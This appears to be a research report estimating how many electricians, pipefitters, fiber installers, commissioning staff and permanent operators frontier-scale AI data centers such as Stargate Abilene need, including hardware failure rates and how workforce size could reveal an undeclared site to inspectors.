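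The 700 extra construction jobs do not show the size of a building crew, because six years after the first data center opened, its builders have mostly moved on. About half of the counties attracted more facilities, so many of the extra jobs probably come from later projects. The estimate may also leave out the first crew, because the years used to match each county with its blend include the time that crew was working.

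Traveling workers are another problem. Contractors report jobs by business location, so an electrician whom a Dallas firm sends to Abilene may be counted in Dallas. Bahar and Wright found only small increases in neighboring counties, but that check would miss workers from other states, like those whose license plates filled the parking lot at Project Jupiter.

A large crew would be easy to see in public payroll statistics if its employers reported their workers honestly and in the right county. The median county's figures imply about 6,400 construction jobs without the data center, so a crew of 1,500 would add nearly a quarter. With accurate reporting, these statistics could therefore help expose a secret site in a small county.

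The estimates are also still changing. In *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Bahar and Wright (2026) describe a revised analysis with about 1,500 facilities and 52 canceled projects. They find fewer jobs than the industry claims and no effect on wages, whereas their May paper found that wages rose by about 3 percent.

Other economists' results on local employment differ too. A study described in Fortune (2026) found that local employment rose by 0.9 percent in the first three years after a county's first data center opened, and by roughly 3.5 percent in the longer term. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* also finds gains in total and construction employment. It uses terrain and access to old fiber routes to separate the effect of data centers from other reasons a county might grow. In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, Hicks studied openings across Texas's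 254 counties and, according to Bahar and Wright, found no measurable effect on total employment.

### CSIS's 140,000 workers

In *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates that building AI infrastructure in the United States will require about 63,000 more skilled tradespeople by 2030 in its low case, just over 100,000 in its middle case and 140,000 in its high case. The high case assumes that AI transforms the economy as much as electricity did. A shorter summary by Smith, *Can the United States Meet Skilled Trade Labor Demand Through 2030?*, gives only the 140,000 figure and doesn't mention that it is the highest of three. CSIS says the research had no direct sponsor and was funded by general donations to the organization.

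The calculation begins with power. CSIS first projected that AI would need 80 GW of new generating capacity by 2030, then cut this to 50 GW on the grounds that chips are busy only about 60 percent of the time. It then multiplied capacity by the labor needed per megawatt. If the 50 GW applies to the data centers as well as to the power plants and lines that supply them, the work adds up as follows:

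| Type of construction | Person-years per MW | Person-years for 50 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | 5 | 250,000 |
| Power generation | 6 | 300,000 |
| Transmission | 0.05 | 2,500 |
| Total | 11.05 | 552,500 |

CSIS divided the labor among ten occupational groups, using federal data on jobs in power projects and commercial construction. It doesn't explain in the text how it converted person-years into 140,000 workers. Spreading 552,500 person-years over four years gives about 138,000 workers, which is close enough to suggest that CSIS did something similar. If so, fewer than half of the 140,000 would build data centers, and most of the others would build power plants.

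The cut from 80 to 50 GW probably makes the CSIS estimate too low, because electricians have to wire a building for its full load even if the chips are often idle. CSIS doesn't give a source for its figure of five person-years per megawatt of data center. Abilene had taken 8.3 person-years per megawatt by June 2026, with four buildings unfinished, and will probably end up at 10 to 12. Work on the gas plant there may explain some of the difference. But if the Abilene rate is typical, CSIS has underestimated the labor for data centers by half.

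At CSIS's rate, a 1 GW site requires 5,000 person-years of labor. Over two years, that is an average crew of 2,500, with a peak of about 5,000 if the work is concentrated as it was at Abilene. This is within the range of 2,500 to 7,500 that the site counts suggest.

### The range of 0.7 to 2.0 workers per megawatt

Chmura, a consultancy that sells labor-market software, gives a much lower figure. *The Real Bottleneck for Data Centers Isn’t Power, It’s People* (YazdanPanah, 2026) reports that direct construction employment generally peaks at 0.7 to 2.0 workers per megawatt, depending on the type of data center. Abilene had 5.3 workers per megawatt in September 2025 and up to 7.5 the following summer.

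YazdanPanah attributes the range to "one recent workforce study" but doesn't name it. The footnote leads to a builders' association press release about how many workers the whole construction industry needs in 2026. The footnotes are probably misnumbered, because that release supports the article's next claim, about labor shortages, while the footnote for that claim leads to Census Bureau spending data. None of the other footnotes leads to an obvious candidate for the study. Without the study, nobody can check who paid for it, how many sites it covered or whether the range is based on a count of workers.

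An example in the same article contradicts the range. Chmura estimated the crew for a 64 MW building of about 500,000 square feet. Based on industry benchmarks for a similar building, it assumed 1.1 million hours of labor over 20 months. It calculated an average of 317 workers and a peak of about 750, or nearly 12 per megawatt. The assumed labor comes to 17,200 hours per megawatt, close to the 16,700 that Abilene had used by June 2026.

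A slower schedule could explain some of the gap. Columbus State University's *Economic and Labor Market Impacts Analysis of a Proposed Data Center Development* found that spreading construction over five years would reduce one Georgia project's direct workforce to about 1,406 a year. Finishing the same work in two years would take about 3,500 workers a year. The table below applies the same calculation to Chmura's 17,200 hours, assuming 2,000 hours per person each year and the example's ratio of peak to average.

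| Time to build | Average workers per MW | Peak workers per MW |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 5.7 | 13.6 |
| 3 years | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| 5 years | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 10 years | 0.9 | 2.0 |

In the unnamed study, each building reportedly takes 18 to 36 months. Even over three years, the peak number of workers per megawatt would be more than three times the top of the study's range. Sixty-hour weeks would lower it only to about 4.5. A builder would need a decade to lower the peak to two workers per megawatt.

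An ordinary data center should need more labor per megawatt than an AI site. CSIS puts a traditional rack at 5 to 10 kilowatts and an AI rack at 40 to 50, so the same power supplies several times as many traditional racks, which need more floor space. Virginia's figures are consistent with a high labor requirement. JLARC cites about 1.5 GW under construction there in 2024, and an estimated 28,000 construction workers would come to about 19 per megawatt. This ratio is rough because the worker estimate covers earlier years. A study of ordinary data centers could still get much lower numbers if it counted only the crews that put up empty shells, before the tenant's electricians and pipefitters arrive.

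The choice of capacity measure matters less, because switching between facility power and IT power can't turn a ratio of 7.5 into 2. Abilene's ratio of 7.5 already uses facility power, the larger measure, and its ratio for IT power is 10.9.

The most likely explanation is that the study divided the crew for one or two buildings by the planned power of an entire campus. JLARC's 1,500 workers would be 2.0 per megawatt on a 750 MW campus and 0.7 per megawatt on a campus of about 2.1 GW, which matches the published range almost exactly. Developers who put up one building at a time would have ratios like these, and YazdanPanah notes that a large campus can take decades. But the match may be a coincidence, and the schedule "per building" suggests that the study's ratios are for single buildings.

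Companies that are building quickly expect to need more workers. Microsoft has announced 2 GW of capacity in Pecos, Texas, and more than 6,000 construction jobs at the peak, according to *How many jobs do data centers create?* (Skinner, 2026). That is more than 3 workers per megawatt, even when divided by the capacity of the whole campus.

An inspector's estimate of a site's size from its workforce depends heavily on the ratio used. If satellite images of parked cars suggested a crew of 2,000 at an undeclared site, the range of 0.7 to 2.0 would imply between 1 and 2.9 GW, while Abilene's peak ratio would imply about 270 MW. Before choosing a ratio, the inspector would have to find out how many buildings were going up at once.

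## Electrical, cooling, network and server-installation crews

In late July 2025 the Abilene site had 2,785 workers, more than 1,200 of them employed by the electrical contractor Rosendin, according to ENR's *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*. The article is one of the few public accounts that break down the crew on a frontier-scale site. The breakdown matters because an electrician who spends a year in the server halls learns far more about a building than a concrete finisher who leaves before the roof is on.

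Three companies share the work at Abilene, with about 90 subcontractors under them. DPR Construction manages the schedule, safety and logistics, and its own employees pour concrete, hang drywall and install low-voltage wiring. Rosendin designs and builds the electrical systems, and Southland Brandt does the same for cooling.

### Electricians

Electricians arrive early and stay until the end. They first bury racks of conduit, the pipes that protect cables, and then run medium-voltage cable from the substation to each building. Microsoft's Fairwater site has 120 miles of this cable underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*. Once a building is closed in, electricians install the transformers, the switchgear that routes and interrupts the current, and the batteries that carry the load until the generators start. Then they hang the busways,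 overhead metal bars that supply power to each row of server racks. *A 21st Century Goldrush*, from the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, the main electricians' union, compares a campus to a power grid without the generation. By the time some union members are equipping a fourth building, others are already back in the second and third.

Rosendin's crew kept growing after July 2025. *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* (Bernstein, 2026) quotes the company's president, Justin Tinoco, as saying that the crew peaked at about 1,800 craft workers at Abilene. Rosendin had also committed 180 supervisors to Abilene by mid-2025. It expects to employ more than 4,000 people across its West Texas sites, and its workers there come from 37 states.

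A server hall at Abilene takes about 10 months from the start of work until it has power, and each building has four halls. The crew that finishes hall A moves to hall C, while the crew from B moves to D. DPR's project lead told ENR that expanding from two buildings to eight let the companies keep the same employees and crews. Reusing workers this way favors the lower end of the estimate of 15,000 to 30,000 different people at Abilene, at least for the skilled trades.

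Estimates of electricians' hours vary widely. CSIS estimates 1,800 electrician-hours per megawatt, or 18 percent of its total for building a data center. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts electricians at 30 to 40 percent of all construction hours. At Abilene's 16,700 hours per megawatt, that share would be 5,000 to 6,700 hours.

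Rosendin's headcounts allow a rough check of CSIS's rate. If its crew averaged 600 people in the first year and 1,500 over the 11 months to June 2026, and each person worked the site's average of about 200 hours a month, the total would be 4.7 million hours, or nearly 4,000 per megawatt. This is more than twice CSIS's rate, even though Rosendin made much of the equipment off site. CSIS's share for electricians is probably too low because it uses federal data on commercial construction, which covers mostly general contractors. Electricians tend to work for specialist firms, which the statistics count separately.

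Unions expect crews of a similar size elsewhere. IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge* asks how a local branch with 500 members can find 1,000 or 2,000 electricians for Meta's Louisiana campus. Meta forecast 5,000 construction jobs there at the time, so electricians would make up 20 to 40 percent. A union official expected a planned group of data centers in Frederick, Maryland, to need at least 1,000 members within months and two or three times as many at the peak. The local branch had 2,400 members.

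These sites draw on the same people. An IBEW representative said "money is moving that same group of people around the country." *A dire electrician shortage is a 'life or death' threat* (Fore, 2026) reports that Microsoft has electricians who commute as far as 75 miles or relocate temporarily. Crusoe raised wages by 30 percent to attract workers to Abilene, according to Bontigui and colleagues. Adding up the crews at ten sites would therefore count some electricians more than once. Many of the electricians at a secret site would also have worked on other data centers and could compare the site with those.

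### Why 45 to 70 percent of the cost isn't 45 to 70 percent of the people

The IBEW often says that 45 to 70 percent of the cost of building a data center goes to the electrical subcontractor. *A 21st Century Goldrush* attributes this range to Mella and Rockwood and says the share varies with the design. Mella is presumably Paul Mella, a 52-year union member who ran a large electrical contractor in Washington. The range is an estimate by people in the business, and the article gives no project accounts to support it.

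Even if the range is right, most of the money pays for equipment. The subcontractor's bill can include transformers, switchgear, batteries and cable, which cost far more than the labor to install them. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that a conventional 50 MW AI hall costs about $14.6 million per megawatt before any servers go in, and that an electrician on site costs about $63 an hour with overtime and premiums. If electricians' pay made up 45 percent of the hall's cost, it would cover about 104,000 hours of work per megawatt. By June 2026, all the trades at Abilene together had worked only 24,300 hours per megawatt of IT power.

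If electricians worked 35 percent of those 24,300 hours, their pay would come to about $540,000 per megawatt, or 4 percent of the construction cost. An owner that buys the electrical equipment itself can sharply cut the electrical subcontractor's share of the budget without reducing the number of electricians. Crusoe, for example, ordered much of Abilene's electrical gear itself and had it waiting on site for Rosendin's crews.

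### Pipefitters, welders and controls technicians

Cooling crews also begin underground, with drains and water mains. They then set the chillers outdoors and weld the large pipes that carry chilled water to the building. Inside, they connect coolant distribution units, which transfer heat from the liquid flowing through the racks to the building's water loop. One model handles about 2 MW and arrives on a frame with its pumps and tanks installed, so the crew only has to connect two pipe loops and a power feed. The crew flushes the pipes before any server is attached, because grit could block the narrow channels in the metal plates on the chips. Controls technicians wire the sensors, valves and pumps to the building management system, the software that runs the cooling.

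The best published number for this work comes from a notice recruiting plumbers and pipefitters for Stargate's Michigan campus, *Are you interested in long-term work on The Barn Data Center Project?* (2026). Their union, the United Association, expects to have 600 to 700 members there at the peak of construction. They would work six 10-hour shifts a week, perhaps rising to 12-hour days, until at least April 2028. Those members would make up 20 to 28 percent of the 2,500 to 3,000 union construction workers promised in Oracle's *Saline Township, Michigan Data Center*.

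The notice lists the campus's capacity as 1.4 GW, while most other accounts list 1 GW. The larger number is probably facility power and the smaller one IT power, since a 40 percent gap is within the usual range. Using 1.4 GW gives 430 to 500 pipefitters per gigawatt of facility power. At Abilene, Southland Brandt expected its workforce, with about 200 field supervisors, to exceed 900, or 750 workers per gigawatt. Its crew may include sheet metal workers and others whom the pipefitters' union doesn't represent.

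Buck (2026), in *Saline Township Data Center Largest Construction Project in Michigan*, wrote on July 8 that more than 2,500 union tradespeople were working at the site, but this number is probably the developers' jobs promise restated as a headcount. It is therefore weak evidence that the crew has already reached its full size. If that many people had worked 50 hours a week from then until September 28, they would have added almost 1.5 million hours, yet Oracle's total since the start of the project was only one million.

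The union's national forecast is much higher than its hiring notice implies. In a guide that helps local branches argue for data centers, the United Association (2026) says that 280,000 to 850,000 members could be needed if 189 GW of projects went ahead at once. That is 1.5 to 4.5 members per megawatt, at least three times the Michigan rate. At the Michigan rate, the same projects would need about 80,000 to 95,000 members. The guide doesn't explain the range, but it lists 562 campuses, and 500 to 1,500 members at each would give almost exactly these totals. If the union calculated the range this way, it used the same round numbers for every campus, regardless of size.

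The guide also says that each data center needs "thousands of miles" of piping and cooling infrastructure. Fairwater has 72.6 miles of mechanical piping. If each foot takes two hours to cut, weld, hang, test and insulate, which is a guess, Fairwater's piping would take about 770,000 labor hours, or about 300 people working 50-hour weeks for a year.

### Fiber installers and testers

Few headcounts include network installers. Chmura lists telecommunications installers, fire alarm installers and millwrights (who set and align heavy machinery) among the trades that would be hard to find for its hypothetical crew of 750. No contractor seems to have published the size of a network crew at a frontier-scale site, but it can be estimated from the amount of cable.

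An Abilene hall has room for 500 racks, but its 25 MW is enough to run fewer than 250 of Nvidia's 100-kilowatt racks. At 50,000 chips per building, each of the four halls has about 174 racks of chips, which leaves space for switches, storage and other equipment. Each rack arrives with the copper cables that join its 72 chips already installed, and the site crew connects the racks to one another.

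Suppose each chip has one cable to the back-end network, so 72 leave each rack. These cables run to a first layer of switches. If the network is to carry full traffic everywhere, about as many cables must run from the first layer to a second, and from the second to a third. That makes three cables per chip, or about 37,500 per hall. Installers lay each cable in an overhead tray, label it, clean the ends, plug it in and test it. At half an hour per cable, one hall takes almost 19,000 hours, or nine to ten weeks for a crew of 40 working 50-hour weeks.

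A 1 GW campus laid out like Abilene would have about 333,000 chips and a million of these cables. At half an hour per cable, the work would take 500,000 hours, or 190 people working for a year. At 15 minutes per cable it would take about 100 people, and at an hour, about 380. Thick cables that bundle many connections would reduce the work, while links to storage and the outside world would add to it.

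The amount of fiber at Fairwater, a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, suggests that a million cables is about right. Tom's Hardware reports that the site has enough fiber to circle the Earth 4.5 times, which is about 180,000 kilometers. If the average cable is 30 meters long and contains eight strands, that is enough for about 750,000 cables.

### Server installers and field engineers

A 1 GW campus on the same plan needs about 4,600 racks of AI chips. Bontigui and colleagues report that insurers may allow only one or two of these racks on a truck because a single accident could destroy so much equipment. Delivering the chips alone would then take 2,300 to 4,600 truckloads.

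Once a rack is connected to power and coolant, technicians check it for leaks and switch it on. They run a burn-in test, keeping the chips at full load for hours or days so that weak parts fail before the rack enters service. The test runs mostly unattended, but someone has to replace the faulty chips and cables it exposes. Software engineers, who may work elsewhere, load the operating software and test groups of racks together.

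The people who install the servers often work for the computers' owner or manufacturer rather than the builder. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips, so its own technicians and contractors would take over a hall from Crusoe's crews. Field engineers from the makers of the racks, switches and cooling units work alongside them, especially when a new hardware model has problems.

Any labor figure for this stage is a guess. If each rack takes 20 to 80 hours of work, 4,600 racks take 92,000 to 368,000 hours, or 35 to 140 people working for a year. Including field engineers, supervisors and the crews who install storage and network racks might raise the total to between 50 and 200. Even at the upper end, server installation needs far fewer people than the electrical work, though installers see more of the computing equipment than almost anyone else on site.

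### Commissioning teams

Commissioning begins in the factory, where inspectors test each large machine before it ships. On site, teams check that it arrived undamaged and is in the right place, start it up, and test the power or cooling system it belongs to. In the final tests of the whole building, they deliberately cut the main power supply or stop a pump. Bontigui and colleagues say all the on-site steps together take three to eight months.

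The slowest step is often the tedious work of checking equipment in the building management system. Every power unit, control panel and sensor has to appear under the right name, and someone has to confirm each signal. A hall can have hundreds of power distribution units, each with dozens or hundreds of signals. If a building had 50,000 signals and two people spent 10 minutes on each, the work would take about 17,000 person-hours, or four and a half months for a team of 17.

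Other specialists test the generators, chillers and protective equipment, usually with the trades who installed them. A photograph in *The DATA CENTER Surge* shows a union electrician and an outside inspector checking a large transformer for hot spots as it goes into service. For a 1 GW campus with three or four buildings in testing at once, 100 to 250 people seems a reasonable guess.

### Builders of on-site power plants

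Abilene's existing substation could supply only 200 MW, so the project added a 340 MW gas plant. Building such a plant requires crane operators to place the turbines, millwrights to align them, pipefitters to bring in the gas and electricians to connect the output. At CSIS's rate of six person-years per megawatt, the Abilene plant took about 2,000 person-years, or 4.1 million hours.

That is a fifth of the 20 million hours Oracle reported for the site. If Oracle's total includes the plant, the labor for the data center alone falls from 16,700 to about 13,300 hours per megawatt. The plant's actual share is probably smaller, because gas turbines arrive largely assembled and CSIS's rate is an average for many kinds of power plants. Still, a secret builder that avoids the grid would need several hundred more people on site, though it would involve fewer at the utility.

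### Moving work into factories

Prefabrication means building part of a data center off site and delivering it ready to install. The simplest version is a skid, a steel frame with several machines already mounted, wired and tested. A module adds walls and a roof, so a complete electrical room can arrive on a truck. The site crew lifts the module onto a foundation, bolts it down and connects it at each end.

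Rosendin's subsidiary Modular Power Solutions, based in McKinney, Texas, built 60 percent of Abilene's electrical infrastructure in a factory. Tinoco told Bernstein that this dramatically reduced the labor needed on site. If building that 60 percent on site would have taken 60 percent of the labor, Rosendin would have needed 4,500 craft workers at Abilene instead of 1,800. That is an upper limit, since the factory-built equipment may have accounted for less than 60 percent of the work.

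Bontigui and colleagues modeled a 50 MW liquid-cooled hall to estimate the effect in more detail. In their model, electrical and mechanical installation takes about 12,000 hours per megawatt when crews do it on site, and 4,500 when as much as possible comes from factories. Licensed electricians' hours fall by about 85 percent. The time from groundbreaking to a hall ready for servers falls by 36 percent, or about eight months.

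Their headcount for the conventional hall is less convincing. They give a peak of about 300 craft workers for 600,000 hours of work. The middle of their range for this stage is nine months, and 300 people would have to average 51 hours a week throughout to finish in that time. So 300 is the average crew size, and the busiest weeks would need considerably more people.

Prefabrication is an exception to the rule that faster schedules need bigger crews, because it cuts on-site labor hours by a larger percentage than it shortens the schedule. If installation took 36 percent less time and 63 percent fewer labor hours, the average crew would shrink by about 40 percent.

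Most of the workers missing from the site are in factories. For a 1 GW campus with Abilene's ratio of IT to facility power, about 5.2 million hours of work would move off site. If factories needed 50% to 100% of those hours to do the same work, they would employ 650 to 1,300 people for two years. A prefabrication shop in Frederick, Maryland, which makes parts for data centers in Virginia, has 120 union electricians in 100,000 square feet. Supplying the campus would take five to eleven shops of that size. How much this helps secrecy depends on whether the factory workers know where their products are going.

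There is less evidence from actual projects than from models. At each of Abilene's first two buildings, crews hung 672 factory-made wall panels at 15 to 20 a day and enclosed the building in less than eight weeks. Southland Industries' *Texas Data Center Project Featured in Building Design and Construction Article* reports that the companies began handing over those buildings after 11 months and delivered every hall in less than 18 months. Prefabrication, a simple design, early equipment deliveries and very large crews all helped.

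Amazon has gone further with Project Houdini, which builds the inside of a server hall in factories in Houston, Salt Lake City and Topeka. According to Bontigui and colleagues, fitting out a hall now takes two to three weeks instead of as many as 15, and each module saves more than 50,000 hours of electricians' work on site. A module must mean a whole hall or close to it, because 50,000 hours is 25 years of work for one person, too much to save on a single factory-built skid about 45 feet long.

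Equipment makers advertise larger gains, but often for a small part of the job. Vertiv's claim of up to 85 percent faster installation, for example, covers only the busways and the panels that separate hot and cold air. Some operators and contractors told Bontigui and colleagues that modules had been unreliable. When one fails, a field crew has to repair it, which offsets some of the labor and time saved.

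Software is also replacing some design work. Aran Industries sells tools that automate the electrical studies and drawings for a site. Bontigui and colleagues say that with these tools, a job that takes several engineers more than two months needs only a few hours of computing and one engineer's review. Designers are a small group, but they see the full plans, so removing a few of them could matter more for secrecy than removing the same number of electricians.

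### A crew for a one-gigawatt campus

The known trade crews at Abilene account for only part of the site's workforce. In mid-2025 the builders expected a peak of nearly 5,000 workers, of whom Rosendin might supply 1,600 and Southland Brandt more than 900. Rosendin's crew grew to 1,800, slightly more than forecast, while the site's peak reached 9,000. Most of the extra 4,000 workers must have worked for companies other than Rosendin.

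Some workers were probably installing servers and networks or building the gas plant, and other electrical contractors may have joined. The count could also include guards, cleaners and drivers, or crews on Microsoft's two buildings next door. Oracle has not published a breakdown.

The table scales the available numbers to 1 GW of facility power, built in about two years with several buildings under way at once. "Documented" means a company, union or analyst published the number, including as a forecast. "Calculated" numbers come from documented ones by arithmetic, and "guessed" ones depend on an assumption with little evidence. The general construction crew is a guess based on Abilene in July 2025, where roughly 700 people would be left after subtracting Southland Brandt's workers, if that company already had 900 there.

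If every crew on site peaked in the same month, the total would be between 3,100 and 5,800 people. Scaling Abilene's peak workforce gives 7,500, which leaves at least 1,700 people whose jobs are unknown.

| Trade | Published evidence | Peak crew for 1 GW | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 1,800 at Abilene, 1.2 GW (documented) | 1,500 (calculated) | 10 months per hall (documented) |
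| Pipefitters, welders and cooling technicians | 600 to 700 in Michigan, 1.4 GW; over 900 at Abilene (documented) | 430 to 750 (calculated) | About 2 years per campus (calculated) |
| Electrical and cooling supervisors | About 380 at Abilene (documented) | 320 (calculated) | About 2 years per campus (guessed) |
| Earthwork, concrete, steel and finishing crews | None by trade | 600 to 1,500 (guessed) | 7 to 11 months per building for groundwork and shell (calculated) |
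| Fiber installers and testers | None | 100 to 380 (guessed) | 9 to 10 weeks per hall with 40 people (guessed) |
| Server installers and field engineers | None | 50 to 200 (guessed) | 1 year per campus (guessed) |
| Commissioning teams | None | 100 to 250 (guessed) | 3 to 8 months per building (documented) |
| Power plant builders, if the site has a plant of about 280 MW | 6 person-years per MW (documented) | Up to 900 on average (calculated) | 18 months (guessed) |
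| Factory workers, off site | 7,500 hours per MW of IT power moved off site (calculated) | 650 to 1,300 on average (guessed) | 2 years (guessed) |

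## Staff needed once the site is running

Nearly all the electricians and pipefitters leave a data center when it is finished, and a much smaller staff takes over. Published figures for the staff at Abilene range from 57 people to nearly 1,700. The low figures are mostly minimums in tax agreements and the high ones come from Oracle, so neither is a reliable measure of how many people the buildings need. Shift lengths and hardware failure rates allow an independent estimate.

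### From 57 jobs to 1,000 at Abilene

The figure of 57 jobs is older than Stargate. In December 2021 Lancium, an energy technology company, announced a $2.4 billion campus in Abilene that would start at 200 MW and create 57 full-time jobs, according to the Texas Economic Development Council (2021). Lancium then planned a mix of ordinary computing and bitcoin mining, as the title of Area Development's *Lancium Plans Abilene, Texas, Data Center-Bitcoin Campus* (2021) indicates. In January 2025 Bloomberg News saw city documents that still required at least 57 full-time positions, at an average wage of $57,600, although Oracle was by then the tenant.

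Forecasts for the site were already higher. In November 2024 the Texas Economic Development Council (2024) projected 100 highly skilled jobs for Crusoe's first two buildings, which total a million square feet. After Crusoe added six more buildings, the Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's business-recruitment agency, raised the forecast to 400 jobs, or at least 50 per building, in *Project Radiance* (2025). The agency called its targets "intentionally conservative benchmarks" in an award application that summer, *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025).

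Some accounts give 357 jobs instead of the agency's 400. That total matches 57 jobs for the original site plus 50 for each of the six new buildings, so it may come from the tax agreements, which the city and county amended in 2025 to cover the larger project.

Oracle's figures are much larger. In September 2025 it forecast nearly 1,700 onsite jobs for the campus and a nearby 600 MW expansion combined. Hunt and colleagues reported that by August 2026 Oracle's representatives were forecasting 1,000 long-term jobs. The forecast probably fell because Microsoft had taken over the expansion, rather than because Oracle expected to run the same buildings with fewer people. If jobs are proportional to power, the original eight buildings would account for 940 to 1,130 of the 1,700 jobs, depending on the power figures used.

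The forecast of 50 jobs per building looks like a rule of thumb from ordinary data centers. JLARC gives the same number for a 250,000-square-foot building. Abilene's buildings are twice that size and use several times as much power, so they probably need more than 50 people each.

### Commitments at other campuses

A job commitment may not indicate how many people a data center site will employ. In a 2026 agreement with Haskell County, Texas, Crusoe's project company committed to creating at least 50 full-time jobs, however many data centers it builds. Contractors' jobs count toward the total, and each worker has to do only "a portion" of the work in the county. If the company falls short, it must make a larger yearly payment to the county, but it isn't in breach. Since that payment is at least $10 million, each missing job would cost the company $200,000 or more a year, far more than a technician's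 salary. The company therefore has good reason to reach 50, but the agreement doesn't indicate how far above 50 the actual number will be.

The table below gives the latest forecast for each site, apart from Haskell County's contractual minimum. Ratios use facility power where possible.

| Site | Permanent jobs | Capacity (MW) | Jobs per MW | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.8 | Company forecast |
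| Vantage Frontier, Texas | over 1,600 | about 2,000 | 0.8 | Company forecast |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | 1,500 | up to 2,800 | 0.5 | Company forecast |
| Microsoft Pecos, Texas | "hundreds" | 2,000 | under 0.5 | Company forecast |
| Meta El Paso, Texas | over 300 | – | – | Company forecast |
| Amazon, northwest Louisiana | 750 | – | – | Company forecast, apparently for three campuses |
| CloudBurst, Guadalupe County, Texas | 480 | – | – | County documents, 10 to 12 buildings |
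| Crusoe, Haskell County, Texas | at least 50 | – | – | Contractual minimum |

The figures for Pecos, El Paso and Louisiana come from Skinner. The Real Deal's *Cloudburst secures tax breaks for Central Texas data center* (2026) gives CloudBurst's figure, which works out to 40 to 48 jobs per building and suggests the same rule of thumb as in Abilene.

Oracle expects more staff than most of the others. Pitcock wrote in March 2026 that Oracle's sites typically employ more than a thousand people and that the company would hire nearly 8,000 across four states. The forecasts for Abilene, Frontier and Project Jupiter account for 4,100 to 4,800 of those. That leaves at least 3,200 for Michigan and Wisconsin, an average of about 1,600 each, which is high for a 1 GW campus like Michigan's.

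Oracle's forecast of 1,500 permanent jobs at Project Jupiter was also unchanged in the summer of 2026, though its construction forecast had nearly tripled since the previous September. A faster schedule could require more builders without changing the number of operators, but Oracle may just not have updated its forecast of permanent jobs.

Staffing figures depend heavily on whether they include contractors. Microsoft employed 325 people across all its Texas data centers, according to a company report from April 2024, and expected to have 791 "full-time employees and contractors" there by the end of 2026. Some of that increase may come from adding contractors to the count.

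### How many people it takes to fill one post

A data center runs around the clock, so each post that must always be staffed, such as control room engineer, needs several employees. A full-time employee is paid for 2,080 hours a year but works about 1,880 after vacation, holidays, sickness and training. A year has 8,760 hours, so filling one post takes about 4.7 people.

Many industrial sites use four crews that rotate through 12-hour shifts. Each person then works an average of 42 hours a week, and someone has to work overtime whenever a colleague is away. A government that kept its staff on site could cut their number by more than half, because two people each working 12 hours a day, seven days a week, can fill a post for as long as they can endure the schedule.

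The number of staff needed for some jobs depends on the layout of the site. For example, a gate needs a guard whether ten trucks arrive or a hundred. The number of server repair technicians depends on how many parts break, so estimating it requires a failure rate.

### How often AI hardware fails

In most large training runs, all the chips work in sync. If one fails, the whole job stops and restarts from the last saved copy of the model, so companies keep careful records of interruptions.

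Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, or about one every three hours, according to its 2024 report. Per chip, this was a large improvement over an earlier Meta model, OPT-175B. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that OPT-175B needed more than 105 restarts in about 60 days on 992 chips.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, give newer figures in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026). A recurring job on about 32,000 chips had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. If each server held eight chips, as is usual for H100s, that is about 0.29 a day per 1,000 chips. They report a failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 chips, nearly three times the rate per chip. They don't explain the difference, but the larger cluster may have been newer, or its servers may have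 held fewer chips.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a much smaller cluster of 504 chips, a rate between those two. The last column of the table applies each rate to 400,000 chips, Epoch AI's estimate of the number at Abilene.

| Training system | Chips | Failures per 1,000 chips per day | Failures per day at 400,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 1.8 | 700 |
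| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 0.47 | 190 |
| 504-chip cluster, 2026 | 504 | 0.61 | 245 |
| Meta recurring job, 2026 | about 32,000 | 0.29 | 115 |
| Meta at 100,000 chips, 2026 | about 100,000 | 0.80 | 320 |

If OPT-175B is excluded, a site like Abilene could have 115 to 320 failures a day that would stop a training job. The number of chips is also uncertain. *OpenAI shows off Stargate AI data center in Texas*, an AP story carried by Value the Markets, gives about 60,000 chips per building instead of 50,000, which would raise the failure estimates by a fifth.

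None of these records appears to come from liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips like those at Abilene. Liquid cooling adds pumps, hoses and connectors that can leak, but cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions in Meta's recurring job, so cooling failures would have to become much more common to change the total much. Newer chips aren't always more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that H100s go less than a third as long between memory errors as the previous generation.

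Failure rates also change as a site ages. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of chips where engineers cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by fixing recurring faults. A new building may therefore need many more technicians in its first months than later, and field engineers would probably do some of the extra work.

### Which failures need a technician

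Salpekar and colleagues classify the 678 interruptions by cause, which allows an estimate of how many required someone to touch the machine. Memory on the AI chips caused 155, faults in other devices inside the server caused 122, faulty processors 50, and network switches or cables 36. Rarer faults in other memory, cooling and sensors bring the total to 376.

Most of the other interruptions were software problems or problems that software could handle. For example, restarting a server usually cleared a fault in its operating system. Many disk failures came from a bug in the disks' built-in software. Another 37 interruptions came from silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error, and Meta traced all of them to seven servers.

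Counting those seven servers as seven repairs gives 383 repairs, or 56 percent of the interruptions. Meta's figure for hardware-related interruptions is 78 percent, but that seems to include planned maintenance and unexplained restarts. Some of the 383 may not have needed a technician, since resetting a chip sometimes clears a memory error.

At 56 percent, Abilene would have about 65 to 180 physical faults a day. Data from IBM provides a rough check. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM as reporting hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many of the failures requiring repair by the vendor. In a 72-chip rack, technicians pull out chips in trays of four, so Abilene has about 100,000 trays. If 2 to 5 percent of the trays failed each month, about 65 to 165 would fail each day. The close match is partly luck, because IBM's servers were a different kind.

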